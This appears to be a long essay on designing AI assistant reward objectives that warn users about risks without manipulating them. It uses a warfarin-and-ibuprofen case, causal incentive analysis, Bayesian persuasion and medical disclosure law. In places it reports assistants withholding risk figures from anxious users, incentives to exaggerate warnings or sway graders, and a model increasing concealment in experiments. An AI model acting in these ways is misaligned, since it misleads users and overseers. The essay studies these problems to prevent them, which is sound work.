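| Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act | None in these cases | Nearly all the bad conduct in these cases | The technique, the changed decision and significant harm |

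## Writing the ban as an objective without silencing useful warnings

Developers train assistants partly by *reinforcement learning*. The model writes replies, a scoring procedure gives each reply a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more common. If the reward depends on what users do after reading a reply, training favours whatever wording produces that behaviour, whether or not it gives them a good reason. This way, an assistant can pick up the indifference to reasons that Klenk describes, even if nobody intended it. Developers could enforce a ban on steering by no longer rewarding any effect that passes through the user's beliefs, but the assistant would then stay silent in the warfarin case.

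### Tracing the route from message to reward

A *causal influence diagram* shows a decision problem with arrows running from causes to effects. It has separate kinds of node for the agent's decision, its utility (the quantity it tries to maximise) and everything else that matters. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to work out which things an agent would benefit from controlling. In one example, a system recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them, but they also affect the user's opinions, which affect clicks too. If emotional users are easier to predict, the system can raise its click rate by showing posts that stir up strong emotions.

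Everitt and colleagues say that the system has an *instrumental control incentive* over the user's opinions. An agent has this incentive over a variable X if its expected utility would change if only X responded as though the agent had made some other decision, while everything else responded to the decision it really made. This must be true for every optimal way the agent could act.

The diagram alone shows where such an incentive could arise. It is possible if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision to X and from X to the utility. For example, an assistant that is rewarded when users are healthy would score higher if this user had never needed warfarin, but it has no such incentive for last year's prescription because no arrow runs from its message to that prescription.

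In the warfarin case, the arrows run from the assistant's message to the user's belief about the risk, then to whether they take another ibuprofen, and then to a possible bleed. Suppose the assistant loses 100 points if the user bleeds, and taking the pill leads to a bleed 20% of the time. All the figures for this case are invented, and the risk is deliberately large. Without a warning, the user takes the pill with probability 0.9. A plain warning lowers that to 0.1, but the assistant loses 1 point for interrupting.

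- Silence has an expected cost of 0.9 × 0.2 × 100 = 18.
- A warning has an expected cost of 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 + 1 = 3.

The warning is therefore worth 15 points. If the assistant gave the warning but the user's belief stayed as it would have been after silence, the expected cost would be 19 instead of 3, so the assistant has an instrumental control incentive over the belief. That incentive leads the assistant to warn the user, but it also favours exaggeration. An inflated warning that cut the user's chance of taking the pill to 0.02 would lower the expected cost to 1.4 and be worth 16.6 points, so training on this objective would push the assistant towards frightening people.

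The diagrams show where an incentive can exist but not how strong it is, and the designer has to know the causal relationships already. They also describe an agent that is optimal for the objective in the drawing, which a trained language model may not be. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reports experiments in which a model playing a profit-maximising character kept increasing its concealment even when this worked against the character's stated objective. The experiments didn't identify a deceptive objective of the model's own. Removing an incentive from the diagram therefore removes one reason for training to produce steering, but the designer still has to check what the model does.

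*Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) instead describes putting a causal influence diagram of the user's request, written as text, in the agent's prompt. The prompt also includes instructions to find the current stage in the diagram and to consider helpfulness and safety before each action. This may help an agent notice a risk, but it doesn't change the training incentives.

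### Cutting the route through belief

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) showed how to train an agent so that it has no instrumental control incentive over chosen parts of the world, termed *delicate*. A delicate part is subtle, meaning designers would struggle to write a reward for it, and manipulable, meaning deliberate action on it can easily do harm. Someone's political beliefs might be an example, since there may be no ethical ranking of political views for a designer to write down, and a system that set out to change them could do a lot of damage.

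Removing an agent's incentive to influence the delicate part makes the agent safe only if that part is also *stable*, meaning that an agent without the incentive is unlikely to harm it by accident. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a thing to a puzzle box, which comes apart easily when pressed the right way in the right spots but survives random fumbling and even use as a mallet.

Their *path-specific objective* counts an action's effects along permitted routes and ignores its effects along forbidden ones. The designer chooses a default action and works out how the delicate part would have turned out after it. The objective then scores the agent's real action as if the delicate part had turned out that way.

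In the paper's simplest example, an agent earns 1 point for reaching an ice cream by a long path and 10 points by a short path, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The path-specific objective scores every action as if the person were still standing there, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. It responds to changes in the delicate part of the environment, here the person's position, but has no reason to cause them.

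If we now treat the warfarin user's belief as delicate, with silence as the default action, the objective scores both options as if the user believed what they would have believed after silence. The chance of taking the pill is then 0.9 either way, and the loss is 18 for silence and 19 for the warning. The warning is now worth minus 1, so the assistant plans the hike without mentioning the ibuprofen.

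Choosing a different default doesn't help. If the designer makes a plain warning the default, the objective scores both options as if the user had heard it and had a 0.1 chance of taking the pill. Silence then has a loss of 2 and the warning a loss of 3, so silence still scores better. The same is true for any fixed default, because a warning helps only by changing what the user believes, and the objective doesn't count that benefit.

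The warfarin belief arguably doesn't meet the method's conditions, so it would be unfair to call this a flaw in the method. A belief about the size of a drug risk has a right answer, which makes it much less subtle than a political opinion. The user's values are subtle, including how much pain relief is worth to them and how much risk they will accept. A designer could cut only the route through values and leave open the one through beliefs about facts. This looks like the right idea, though it assumes the two routes can be kept separate.

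Even where the conditions hold, side effects remain. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a simulation of content recommendation with ten types of user and ten types of article, treating users' preferences as delicate. The path-specific objective slowed the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing recommendation accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. But preferences still drifted, because simulated users become more interested in whatever they see, so even a recommender that chose articles at random changed their preferences somewhat.

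Farquhar and colleagues treated users' loyalty to the service as ordinary rather than delicate, assuming that earning it through good recommendations is fine. That choice would be risky for a chat assistant, since flattery can earn loyalty too. They say that deciding what counts as delicate is a complicated ethical decision.

The objective is also hard to measure because it depends on what would happen if the user received the warning but kept the belief they would have had without it, and no experimenter can put a real person in that position. Farquhar and colleagues report that experiments can't identify these quantities except for effects over a single time step. In a conversation, the problem begins with the user's first reply. The assistant's opening message affects that reply, which then affects both where the conversation goes (a permitted route) and what the user comes to believe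 (a forbidden one). A developer can calculate the objective in a simulation, or approximate it under further assumptions, but the result is only as good as the simulated user.

### Scoring the message before anyone reacts

Everitt and colleagues fixed their recommender by changing its reward. They rewarded it for the clicks that a separately trained model predicted from the user's preferences, instead of for real clicks. Changing the user's opinions then no longer increased the reward, but finding posts the user would like still did. The model had to predict the clicks of the original user, before they had seen any of the system's posts, because otherwise its predictions would include the effects of earlier posts. They suggested training the model to estimate how many clicks each post would get if the system offered it on its own.

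A designer can do much the same for an assistant by having a grader score each reply for accuracy and coverage before the user sees it. Suppose a reply earns 10 points for mentioning a danger that bears on the user's plans, loses 10 for misstating the size of that danger, and loses 1 for interrupting. An accurate warning then scores 9, and an exaggerated one scores minus 1. The assistant still gives the warning, but the user's belief no longer affects the reward.

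The outcome then depends heavily on who decides what a reply should cover. A developer who wanted fewer people to take ibuprofen could require three facts about bleeding and none about pain relief, and an assistant trained on that checklist would get full marks while steering users away from the drug. The points also have to reflect how much each fact matters to the particular user. If mentioning any danger earned 10 points and carried a penalty of 1, the assistant would score higher by listing every remote hazard of hiking in the rain.

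The grader also forms beliefs about the reply, and the reward depends directly on those beliefs. Everitt and colleagues note that the old worry about an advanced AI manipulating its human overseer fits the same pattern, as an instrumental control incentive over the overseer's behaviour. A grader who checks the reply against a drug-interaction database is harder to sway than one who judges it by how careful it sounds.

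This reward also doesn't depend on whether the person understands the explanation. An accurate and complete paragraph about gravitational acceleration would earn the full reward even if it left the physics student as confused as before.

### Scoring what the listener ends up believing

Rewarding the assistant for the accuracy of the user's belief deals with that last problem. The reward has to use a *proper scoring rule*, a formula for grading probability judgements that gives people their best expected score when they state the probability they actually hold. The simplest is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is p and the user believes q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The assistant can reduce only the first term, which is zero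 when q equals p.

Suppose the warfarin user puts the risk at 2% before any warning, at 20% after the plain one and at 60% after the inflated one. The true figure is 20%, so the avoidable errors are 0.0324, 0 and 0.16. If the assistant loses 100 points per unit of error and still loses 1 point for giving a warning, the plain warning scores 2.24 points higher than silence and the inflated one scores 13.76 points lower.

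| What the reward counts | Plain warning, compared with silence | Inflated warning, compared with silence |
|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided | +15 | +16.6 |
| Harm avoided, with the route through belief cut | −1 | −1 |
| Accuracy and coverage of the message | +9 | −1 |
| Accuracy of the user's belief | +2.24 | −13.76 |

An assistant with this reward has an instrumental control incentive over the user's belief by design, but the user's next action doesn't affect the reward. Suppose their knee hurts so badly that relief is worth 30 points to them, against an expected loss of 20 from the bleeding risk. A fully informed person with those priorities would take the pill. An assistant rewarded for avoiding harm would still gain by talking them out of it. One rewarded for accurate belief would tell them the risk is 20% and gain nothing either way from their decision.

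The reward is only as good as the developer's knowledge of p, which is much better for drug interactions than for tax policy. A false story about a neighbour who bled to death would also receive the full reward if it moved the user's estimate from 2% to 20%. As Tarsney's test showed, an inflated warning can look like an improvement if the evaluator considers only whether a danger exists. A designer would probably want to grade the message as well as the belief, so that the assistant isn't rewarded for using dishonest means to produce an accurate estimate.

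### The informative and the persuasive speaker

In cognitive science, the *rational speech act* framework is a formal model of speakers who choose their words for the effect on a listener's beliefs. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) extends it to speakers with a hidden agenda. In the paper's notation, w is the true state of the world, w* is the state the speaker wants the listener to believe in, and u is something the speaker could say. P(w given u) is the probability that a listener who takes u at face value assigns to w after hearing it.

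| Speaker | Score for saying u |
|---|---|
| Informative | ln P(w given u) |
| Persuasive | ln P(w* given u) |
| Mixed | ln P(w given u) + β × ln P(w* given u) |

The informative speaker's score is the logarithmic scoring rule, another proper scoring rule, applied to the listener's belief. The persuasive speaker's score uses the same formula with a target belief in place of the truth. In the mixed case, β sets how much the agenda counts.

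The informative and persuasive scores differ only when the target is false. Ibuprofen really is dangerous for the warfarin user, so if an assistant tells them this, nobody could tell from that conversation whether it is an informative or a persuasive speaker.

A second user takes no other medicines, and a few days of ibuprofen is safe for them. A plain answer would leave them 10% sure that it is dangerous, and an alarming one 60% sure. The informative speaker prefers the plain answer because it leaves the user 90% sure of the truth instead of 40%. The persuasive speaker prefers the alarming answer because its target is "dangerous". The mixed speaker also prefers the alarming answer once β exceeds ln(0.9/0.4) ÷ ln(0.6/0.1), or about 0.45. An assistant could therefore give accuracy more than twice the weight of its agenda and still mislead this user.

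Listeners have some protection because they can allow for a speaker's motives. Barnett and colleagues tested this with a game called the Stick Contest, in which two contestants see five sticks hidden from a judge and each shows the judge one. The judge knows that one contestant wins if the judge decides the sticks average more than five inches, and the other wins if the judge decides they average less. A six-inch stick is weak evidence that the average is above five. But if the contestant who wants the judge to think so shows it, it also suggests that none of the other sticks is longer.

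Of the 723 participants in the final sample, 485 said beforehand that they expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. Weak evidence backfired in this group, whose average judgement was 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral. The other 238 expected contestants to hold something back, and their average was 50.1.

For an assistant, this means a reputation for steering would lead users to misread its honest warnings. A user who thinks the assistant always makes the most alarming case it can might read two measured sentences about ibuprofen and conclude that the risk is trivial. Users who take everything at face value wouldn't make that mistake, but a biased assistant could mislead them more easily.

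### How an honest signal can steer

Even a listener who reasons perfectly and knows what the speaker is doing has only limited protection against being steered. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both initially believe there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including which witnesses to question and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full result truthfully.

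If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge always acquits. If he finds out everything, she convicts the guilty 30%. His best investigation points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three-sevenths of innocent ones. It points to guilt in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of cases, and half of those defendants are guilty. A 50% chance of guilt is just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% of all defendants are innocent.

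The prosecutor never lies, and on average he doesn't shift the judge's belief. Her belief that the defendant is guilty ends up at 50% in six cases out of ten and at 0% in the other four, which averages to the 30% she started with. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the only limit Bayes's rule puts on a sender is that the average belief must equal the starting belief. An evaluator who looked for steering by measuring the average change in belief would find none, although the conviction rate had risen from zero to 60%.

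| Investigation | Convictions | Expected Brier error | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.21 | 70% |
| The prosecutor's choice | 60% | 0.15 | 70% |
| Full disclosure | 30% | 0 | 100% |

With no investigation, the judge's expected Brier error is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. After the prosecutor's investigation, the error is 0.25 in the 60% of cases that point to guilt and zero in the rest, or 0.15 overall. The judge is better informed, but her verdicts are no more accurate, and all the benefit goes to the prosecutor. Asking whether users know more after talking to an assistant than they did before is therefore too weak a test. The test has to compare what they know with what they would have known if the assistant had told them everything useful it could.

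Adding some reward for accuracy to another goal may not be enough either. Suppose the prosecutor gains 1 point for a conviction and loses λ points for each unit of Brier error. On average, he gets 0.6 − 0.15λ points from his steering investigation and 0.3 from full disclosure, so he keeps steering unless λ exceeds 2.

An assistant that searches the web is in a similar position, because it chooses what to look up. It could summarise every page faithfully and still steer the user by searching for "ibuprofen warfarin deaths" instead of "ibuprofen warfarin risk". Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the judge knows how the prosecutor designed his investigation. Users seldom know how an assistant chose its searches, so they are probably easier to steer than the judge.

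Kamenica and Gentzkow found that bringing a sender's preferences closer to the receiver's can sometimes reduce how much the sender communicates. A developer therefore can't assume that an assistant which mostly wants what users want will be open with them.

### Asking permission, or not predicting the listener

Another fix is to let the assistant try to change a user's belief only when the user has asked it to. This works well for the student who came for help with physics and the user who wrote "Change my mind" about taxes. It also keeps the assistant from lecturing the Moon-landing sceptic. But it fails the warfarin user, who asked only about a hike. The assistant could assume, surely correctly, that anybody planning a hike wants to hear about the danger, but it would still be guessing what the user wants. A setting that asks new users whether they want unprompted health warnings would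 be more honest, though some people would skip it.

Steven Byrnes discusses the wider problem in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. One commenter there suggests that an AI shouldn't optimise for influencing people's beliefs except in certain permitted ways, most of them "myopic", meaning that the AI helps people understand the question in front of them and ignores what they may do as a result. The commenter would sometimes let it go further if it did so openly, for instance by leaving a note that explains its worry. A note about ibuprofen at the top of the itinerary would be an example.

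Another commenter points out that permission isn't a complete defence, because some people who agree to coaching or therapy later feel that the coach or therapist manipulated them. An assistant that gains from having permission also has an incentive to get users to grant it.

A more drastic repair is to build an answerer that never predicts the effects of its words. It would spend a fixed amount of computation working out the best answer and then print it. It couldn't plan to mislead the warfarin user, because that would require predicting what they would believe. If it answered only the question it was asked, it wouldn't mention ibuprofen, but a developer could fix this by having it also answer a standing question about whether anything the user mentioned is dangerous.

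This doesn't remove steering that enters through training. If a developer keeps whichever warning worked best on earlier users, the model can steer later users without predicting their reactions. Current language models also seem to consider what the other party knows. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* reports experiments in which the recipient's information causally affected the model's preferences. An answerer that ignores its listener would be a poor tutor, since it couldn't notice that the student's mistake comes from watching feathers fall.

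### Whether explaining and manipulating can be separated

Stuart Armstrong has argued that an explainer and a manipulator use the same methods. A completely well-meaning AI that knows far more than you do and wants to tell you something important will simplify, leave out details (including some that are arguably relevant), stress whatever helps you follow and play down whatever would confuse you. A clever manipulator would do the same. Truthfulness doesn't distinguish them, because a speaker can manipulate you by choosing the order in which it presents the whole truth.

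Armstrong thinks the only difference left is whether you end up with a better understanding. But a developer who rewards better understanding gives the AI a reason to try to produce particular states of mind in you, which sounds a lot like manipulation. He still thinks developers can ban extreme practices, and he expects an AI whose values are closer to ours to need less manipulation, and less serious kinds.

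He is right about the methods, which is a good reason not to define steering by a list of forbidden techniques. His last step is weaker. Both the informative and the persuasive speaker aim at a state of the listener's mind, but only the informative speaker's aim depends on what is true. If new evidence showed that warfarin and ibuprofen were safe together, an informative assistant would start saying so. But someone has to specify what is true during training. On a contested question, the developer's own opinion would serve as w, and the informative objective would become a persuasive one.

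In 2024 Max Harms, another AI-safety researcher, proposed a stopgap that Byrnes discusses. Harms said he didn't know how to define the difference between good counsel and manipulation, so he suggested penalising both. The AI would lose points for any difference between the person's values and what they would have been if it had done nothing. Harms conceded that this would discourage the AI even from talking about the history of philosophy. The penalty could also stop it from protecting someone against another manipulator, since that help would also change how the person's values turned out.

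Byrnes objected that the stopgap could penalise an AI for stating plain facts, because facts can change what people want. In the comments, Harms replied that he had meant *terminal* values, the things people want for their own sake, rather than the plans they make to get them. His AI could change his plan to go to a shop by telling him it was closed, but it shouldn't change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering. Byrnes then edited his post to say that he might have overstated the point.

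On that reading, the stopgap allows the warfarin warning, because the user wants to stay healthy both before and after hearing it, and only their plan for the sore knee changes. At first sight, the stopgap also allows the physics lesson and the evidence about the Moon landings. Byrnes still thinks the distinction is too complex and abstract for him to build into the kind of AI he studies, whose learning and motivation would work somewhat like a human brain's. He declines to say whether language models would have the same problem.

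### Aiming at understanding but not at the verdict

Byrnes also considers an AI that supplies relevant information and doesn't care what people end up wanting. He sees a lot of merit in this idea but rejects it, because nobody can successfully explain something new and counterintuitive without caring whether the listener understands. An AI that didn't care what people believed after the conversation would give useless or incomprehensible explanations. He wants an AI more like a "disagreeable nerd" who notices where people are confused and works out how to correct them.

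This is a strong objection to an assistant that ignores its listener altogether. The student's tutor has to care whether she has followed the argument about the tied stones, or it won't know to try a different one. But it can care about that without caring whether she accepts the conclusion. A commenter on Byrnes's post proposes an AI that would try to make people fully understand the evidence and arguments it had found, but wouldn't optimise for what they concluded. If they understood an argument and dismissed it out of bias, the AI wouldn't try to get round the bias.

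As a training objective, this would reward the assistant only for how well the user understands the evidence, not for the verdict or actions that follow. Because the verdict doesn't affect the reward, the assistant has no instrumental control incentive over it by the test of Everitt and colleagues. The warfarin user would count as a success if they could say roughly how likely a bleed is and what the signs are, even if they then took the pill. The Moon-landing sceptic, provided he wanted to discuss the subject, would count as a success if he could explain why historians trust the records, even if he still thought NASA had faked them.

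One weakness of the proposal is that someone has to decide which evidence the user should understand. As the prosecutor showed, a careful selection of true statements can settle the verdict. A fair list for the warfarin user would include how well ibuprofen works and what else might help the knee.

Graders may also confuse understanding with agreement. A grader might pass 90% of the people who accept a conclusion but only 60% of those who understand the argument equally well and reject it. The assistant would then have an incentive to persuade people, because each person it persuaded would raise its chance of reward by 30 percentage points. Written questions with fixed answers would reduce this problem. A test might ask the sceptic what the laser reflectors on the Moon are for, without asking whether he believes they are there.

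For some subjects the split hardly exists. If a student believes heavier objects fall faster and then sees that this leads to a contradiction, she has more or less given up the belief already. This does no harm in physics, where the conclusion is well established and she can check the reasoning herself. It matters more when a developer presents a disputed conclusion as though it followed just as directly.

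Byrnes's remaining objection is that beliefs and desires are entangled. Somebody who learns how pigs live on factory farms may come to care more about pigs, and it would be odd to say that the facts had merely corrected a plan. An assistant that aimed only at understanding would still change what people want whenever understanding changes it. But it wouldn't deliberately steer their desires, because it would have no reason to pick facts for that effect. In Farquhar and colleagues' terms, the change in desires would be a side effect, and therefore acceptable only if people's desires are stable.

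A person's preferences are probably stable over one conversation about a painkiller. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences may be stable because they already withstand competing pressures from many directions. An assistant that somebody consults several times a day for years is a different sort of pressure, and accurate warnings alone might gradually make a person more fearful of medicines than they would like to be. A reward for understanding wouldn't measure that change, so a developer would have to follow the same users over months and ask what they want as well as what they know.

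## Warning a user, with medical disclosure as the guide

Doctors have to warn patients about dangers and then let them decide, and courts and researchers have spent decades working out how. An assistant needs similar guidance, because neither a rule against steering nor a path-specific objective gives it a reason to mention the ibuprofen. Medicine has a standard for which risks to mention and a good deal of evidence about how wording affects people's choices.

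### Whether to raise the risk unasked

Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes, was pregnant and anxious about a vaginal birth. She had a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, an emergency in which the baby's shoulders get stuck during delivery. Her obstetrician didn't tell her, and later testified that she kept this risk from diabetic women because most would then ask for a caesarean, which she thought was against their interests. Shoulder dystocia did occur, and the baby was severely injured.

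In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The court rejected the older *Bolam* test for the disclosure of risks, which protected a doctor who kept quiet if a responsible body of medical opinion supported the silence.

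The obstetrician's policy steered women by omission, although she meant well. She wanted them to make a particular choice and left out the fact most likely to lead them away from it. An assistant that hid how well ibuprofen works to discourage people from taking it would be doing the same thing.

The judges refused to set a percentage above which a risk becomes material. Whether a risk is material depends on what the harm would do to the patient's life, how much the treatment's benefits matter to them, and what the alternatives and their risks are. A reasonable person in the warfarin user's position would want to know about the risk of a serious bleed, because it could start several hours' walk from a road and any pharmacy sells a safer painkiller. Under the second half of the test, even a small increase in risk is material if the user has mentioned that a stomach bleed once put them in hospital.

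Montgomery had gone to a doctor about the birth, whereas the warfarin user asked only about a hike. Interrupting people with too many warnings can lead them to ignore the warnings. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of computerised drug-safety alerts in 2006 and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of the alerts. If an assistant attaches a warning to every mention of a medicine, its users will probably learn to skip the warnings too.

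The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, offers a workable threshold for warnings in its guidance. As the UK Supreme Court noted, the Council tells doctors to disclose a possible serious outcome even if the risk is very small, and less serious complications if they are frequent. If a user hasn't asked for a warning, it also needs to relate to something they have said.

The ibuprofen warning passes the test because the user named both drugs. A general reminder that hikers can get heatstroke fails it unless the route crosses a desert. An assistant can usually spot the drug combination, since *Navigating the potential and pitfalls of large language models* reports that language models can identify and explain the risks of specific drug combinations, including those involving over-the-counter medicines.

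### What to include

If a warning names a danger but no alternative, the user is worried and still has a sore knee. Under *Montgomery*, doctors must also tell patients about reasonable alternatives, and a later case settled who decides what is reasonable. Neil McCulloch, aged 39, went into hospital in 2012 with chest pains. His cardiologist didn't mention anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen, which treat pericarditis (inflammation around the heart), because he had no clear diagnosis of it and told her he wasn't in pain. He died the day after he went home, and his family sued.

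In the UK Supreme Court's *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the judges unanimously found for the hospital. Suppose ten treatments are possible and a doctor, supported by a responsible body of medical opinion, considers only four reasonable. Under the ruling, she must explain those four, with their advantages and risks, but needn't mention the other six. The family's lawyer objected that a patient might then never hear of a treatment that another responsible doctor would have offered. The judges replied in the full judgment (Incorporated Council of Law Reporting, *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board*, 2024) that listing every conceivable option can hinder understanding as much as listing too few. They also accepted that patients can ask for more information or less.

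An assistant also has to shorten the list, and relying on published clinical advice is safer than relying on its own preferences. The NHS's *Taking warfarin with other medicines and herbal supplements* advises against taking ibuprofen with warfarin unless a doctor has said it's OK, and recommends paracetamol at the lowest dose that controls the pain. Taking more than four 500 mg paracetamol tablets in 24 hours for longer than a few days can also raise the risk of bleeding, so an assistant that recommends paracetamol should mention that limit.

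Doctors may withhold information about a risk if they reasonably believe that disclosing it would seriously harm the patient's health. This is the *therapeutic exception*, and the judges in *Montgomery* warned against abusing it. The exception doesn't let doctors hide a risk to stop a patient from making what they consider a bad choice.

The exception is most tempting when warning patients about a side effect makes it more likely, known as the *nocebo* effect. In 2007 Nicola Mondaini and colleagues reported a trial in which they gave finasteride to men with enlarged prostates and told only some of them that it could cause sexual problems. About 44% of the men who were told reported such problems, compared with 15% of the others. Withholding the warning from everyone would have spared some men distress, but it would also have left those with a genuine reaction unable to recognise it.

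A patient may decline to hear about risks, so an assistant can offer to leave out the mild side effects and explain that expecting them can bring them on. It should still warn a user who takes warfarin with ibuprofen about stomach bleeding, because reading about the bleeding doesn't cause it. But a badly frightened user might stop the warfarin instead of the ibuprofen and risk a clot, so the warning should say which drug it is about.

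### How to state the risk

*Bleeding risk using non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs with anticoagulants after venous thromboembolism* (2025) followed 51,794 Danish patients who started blood thinners after a clot. Hospitals diagnosed 3.5 bleeds per 100 patients per year while patients were not taking anti-inflammatory painkillers, and 6.3 while they were. That is one extra bleed for every 36 patients who take the painkillers for a year.

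In its headline announcing the study, the European Society of Cardiology said that the risk doubles, which is also true. If the extra risk were spread evenly over the year, three days of painkillers would cause about one extra bleed in 4,300 people, though the real short-term risk may well be higher, especially for older patients. A writer could choose the doubling to frighten the warfarin user or the one in 4,300 to reassure them.

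A British study shows why the absolute figures are more useful. Penner, Gavan and colleagues (2022), in *Does coprescribing nonsteroidal anti‐inflammatory drugs and oral anticoagulants increase the risk*, compared 3,177 patients who received both kinds of drug with 3,177 similar patients who received only the blood thinner. There were 45 major bleeds per 1,000 patients a year among those who received both, and 17 among the others. This nearly threefold increase was larger than the relative increase in Denmark, but both studies found about 28 extra bleeds per 1,000 patients a year. That match is partly coincidence, because the Danish team counted any bleed that a hospital diagnosed, not just major ones. Neither study was limited to warfarin, and neither randomised patients, so those who took painkillers may have been at higher risk anyway.

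Relative figures persuade people more than absolute ones. *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* (Farmer, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which 57% of patients would choose a medicine when they saw its benefit in relative terms, but only 15% when they saw it in absolute terms. In another study it cites, 94% of doctors called a drug effective when given the relative figure, and 68% when given the absolute one.

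Farmer and colleagues ran an experiment on the BBC News website, using a real story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment. Some readers read that eating mushrooms cut the risk by 50%, and others read that it cut the risk from 19 in 100 to 9 in 100. Of the 1,093 readers in the analysis, those who saw only the relative figure guessed the absolute risks about right on average, with medians of 17 and 9. But their individual guesses were often far off, with a median error of 11 percentage points on the higher risk. The median error was zero for readers who had seen the absolute figures and only had to remember them. Readers found the absolute version no less interesting and no harder to understand. About 80% of the readers had degrees, so the gap might be wider among the general public.

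People misjudge risks more when words replace numbers. European regulators use "common" for side effects that affect between 1% and 10% of people. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* describes a study of 120 people taking statins. Those told that a side effect was "common" put the risk at 34.2% on average, while those given the equivalent number put it at 8.1%.

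Chatbots have shown the same weakness. *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker, 2025) tested how four chatbots interpreted such words, using 800 prompts for each chatbot. When the chatbots had to give a number, their average estimates for "common" ranged from 16.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 65.5% for Gemini 2.0. When they did not have to, ChatGPT-4o gave no number 93.5% of the time and Claude 30.9%. The odds of getting no number were more than four times as high when the prompt sounded anxious, and more than three times as high when the condition was severe.

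That amounts to using a therapeutic exception, without anyone's authorisation, on the people with most reason to want the figure. The researchers tested these models in March 2025 and all four are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current assistants. They still give developers something specific to test.

Even exact numbers can mislead. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), McNeil, Pauker, Sox and colleagues asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Surgery carries a risk of death during treatment but gives a better chance of being alive after five years. Some people read that 90 of 100 patients survive surgery, and others that 10 of 100 die. Overall, 75% of those who read the survival version chose surgery, compared with 58% of those who read the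 death version. All three groups, including the physicians, found surgery more attractive in the survival version.

Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, suspected that this happens because people misread the figures. Psychologists usually explain it as an emotional response to the mention of death. In the mortality version, 10 of 100 patients die during surgery, 32 have died by one year and 66 by five years. Each figure includes the one before, but some readers added them up and got 108 deaths among 100 patients. With the original wording, 81.3% of the 150 students in their first experiment chose surgery in the survival version and 20.0% in the mortality version. When they wrote "22 more" and "34 more" instead, the two shares were nearly equal, at 73.3% and 71.1%.

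That second comparison had only 45 students in each group, too few to rule out a gap as large as the original 17 points. Still, it suggests that clear arithmetic removes much of the problem. Giving both versions together, which is the usual advice, isn't neutral either. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people who saw both sets of figures leaned towards surgery, much like those who saw only the survival figures.

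### What balance costs

Michael Blastland, Alexandra Freeman and colleagues collected advice of this kind in *Nature* in 2020, based on the principle that experts should inform people, not persuade them. They recommended presenting benefits and harms in the same format, being open about uncertainty, stating how good the evidence is, and addressing likely misunderstandings in advance. They also warned against false balance, so an assistant following their advice wouldn't present whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin as an open question.

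Admitting drawbacks can increase the public's trust, though many health officials worry that it will reduce it. Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues tested this in 2021 with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes, who read different descriptions of a COVID-19 vaccine. Openness about its negative features made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered trust and didn't raise acceptance. In 2022 John Kerr and colleagues compared balanced and persuasive messages about vaccines and nuclear power. Overall, readers trusted the balanced messages at least as much as the persuasive ones, and people who started out neutral or sceptical trusted them more.

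So a balanced message can make people less likely to comply now, at least when the facts include bad news about what the speaker wants them to do. An assistant that talks to the same person every day has more reason to accept that than a one-off campaign does.

Balanced information also seems to help people choose. Patient *decision aids* are leaflets, videos or websites that set out the options with their benefits and harms, and help patients work out what matters to them. The Cochrane review *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024) pooled 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants. Compared with usual care, the aids raised knowledge scores by about 12 points out of 100 and nearly doubled the proportion of people who understood the risks accurately. People who used the aids were also 75% more likely to make an informed choice that fitted their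 values, though the reviewers were less certain of that result. They regretted their decisions about as much as people who received usual care.

The people in those trials already knew they had a decision to make, often about surgery or screening, but the warfarin user doesn't. A full decision aid would be out of place in a hiking plan, but the assistant can use the same structure in a few sentences by naming the choice, the risk and the alternative.

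### Whether to recommend

Someone who has just learned that their painkiller could cause a serious bleed may not want a table of options. In 1996 Timothy Quill and Howard Brody criticised doctors who list the choices but withhold their own view out of respect for autonomy. They argued that patients often need a doctor's experience and recommendation to choose well. A frightened person who asks "What should I do?" and hears that it's a personal decision may reasonably feel abandoned.

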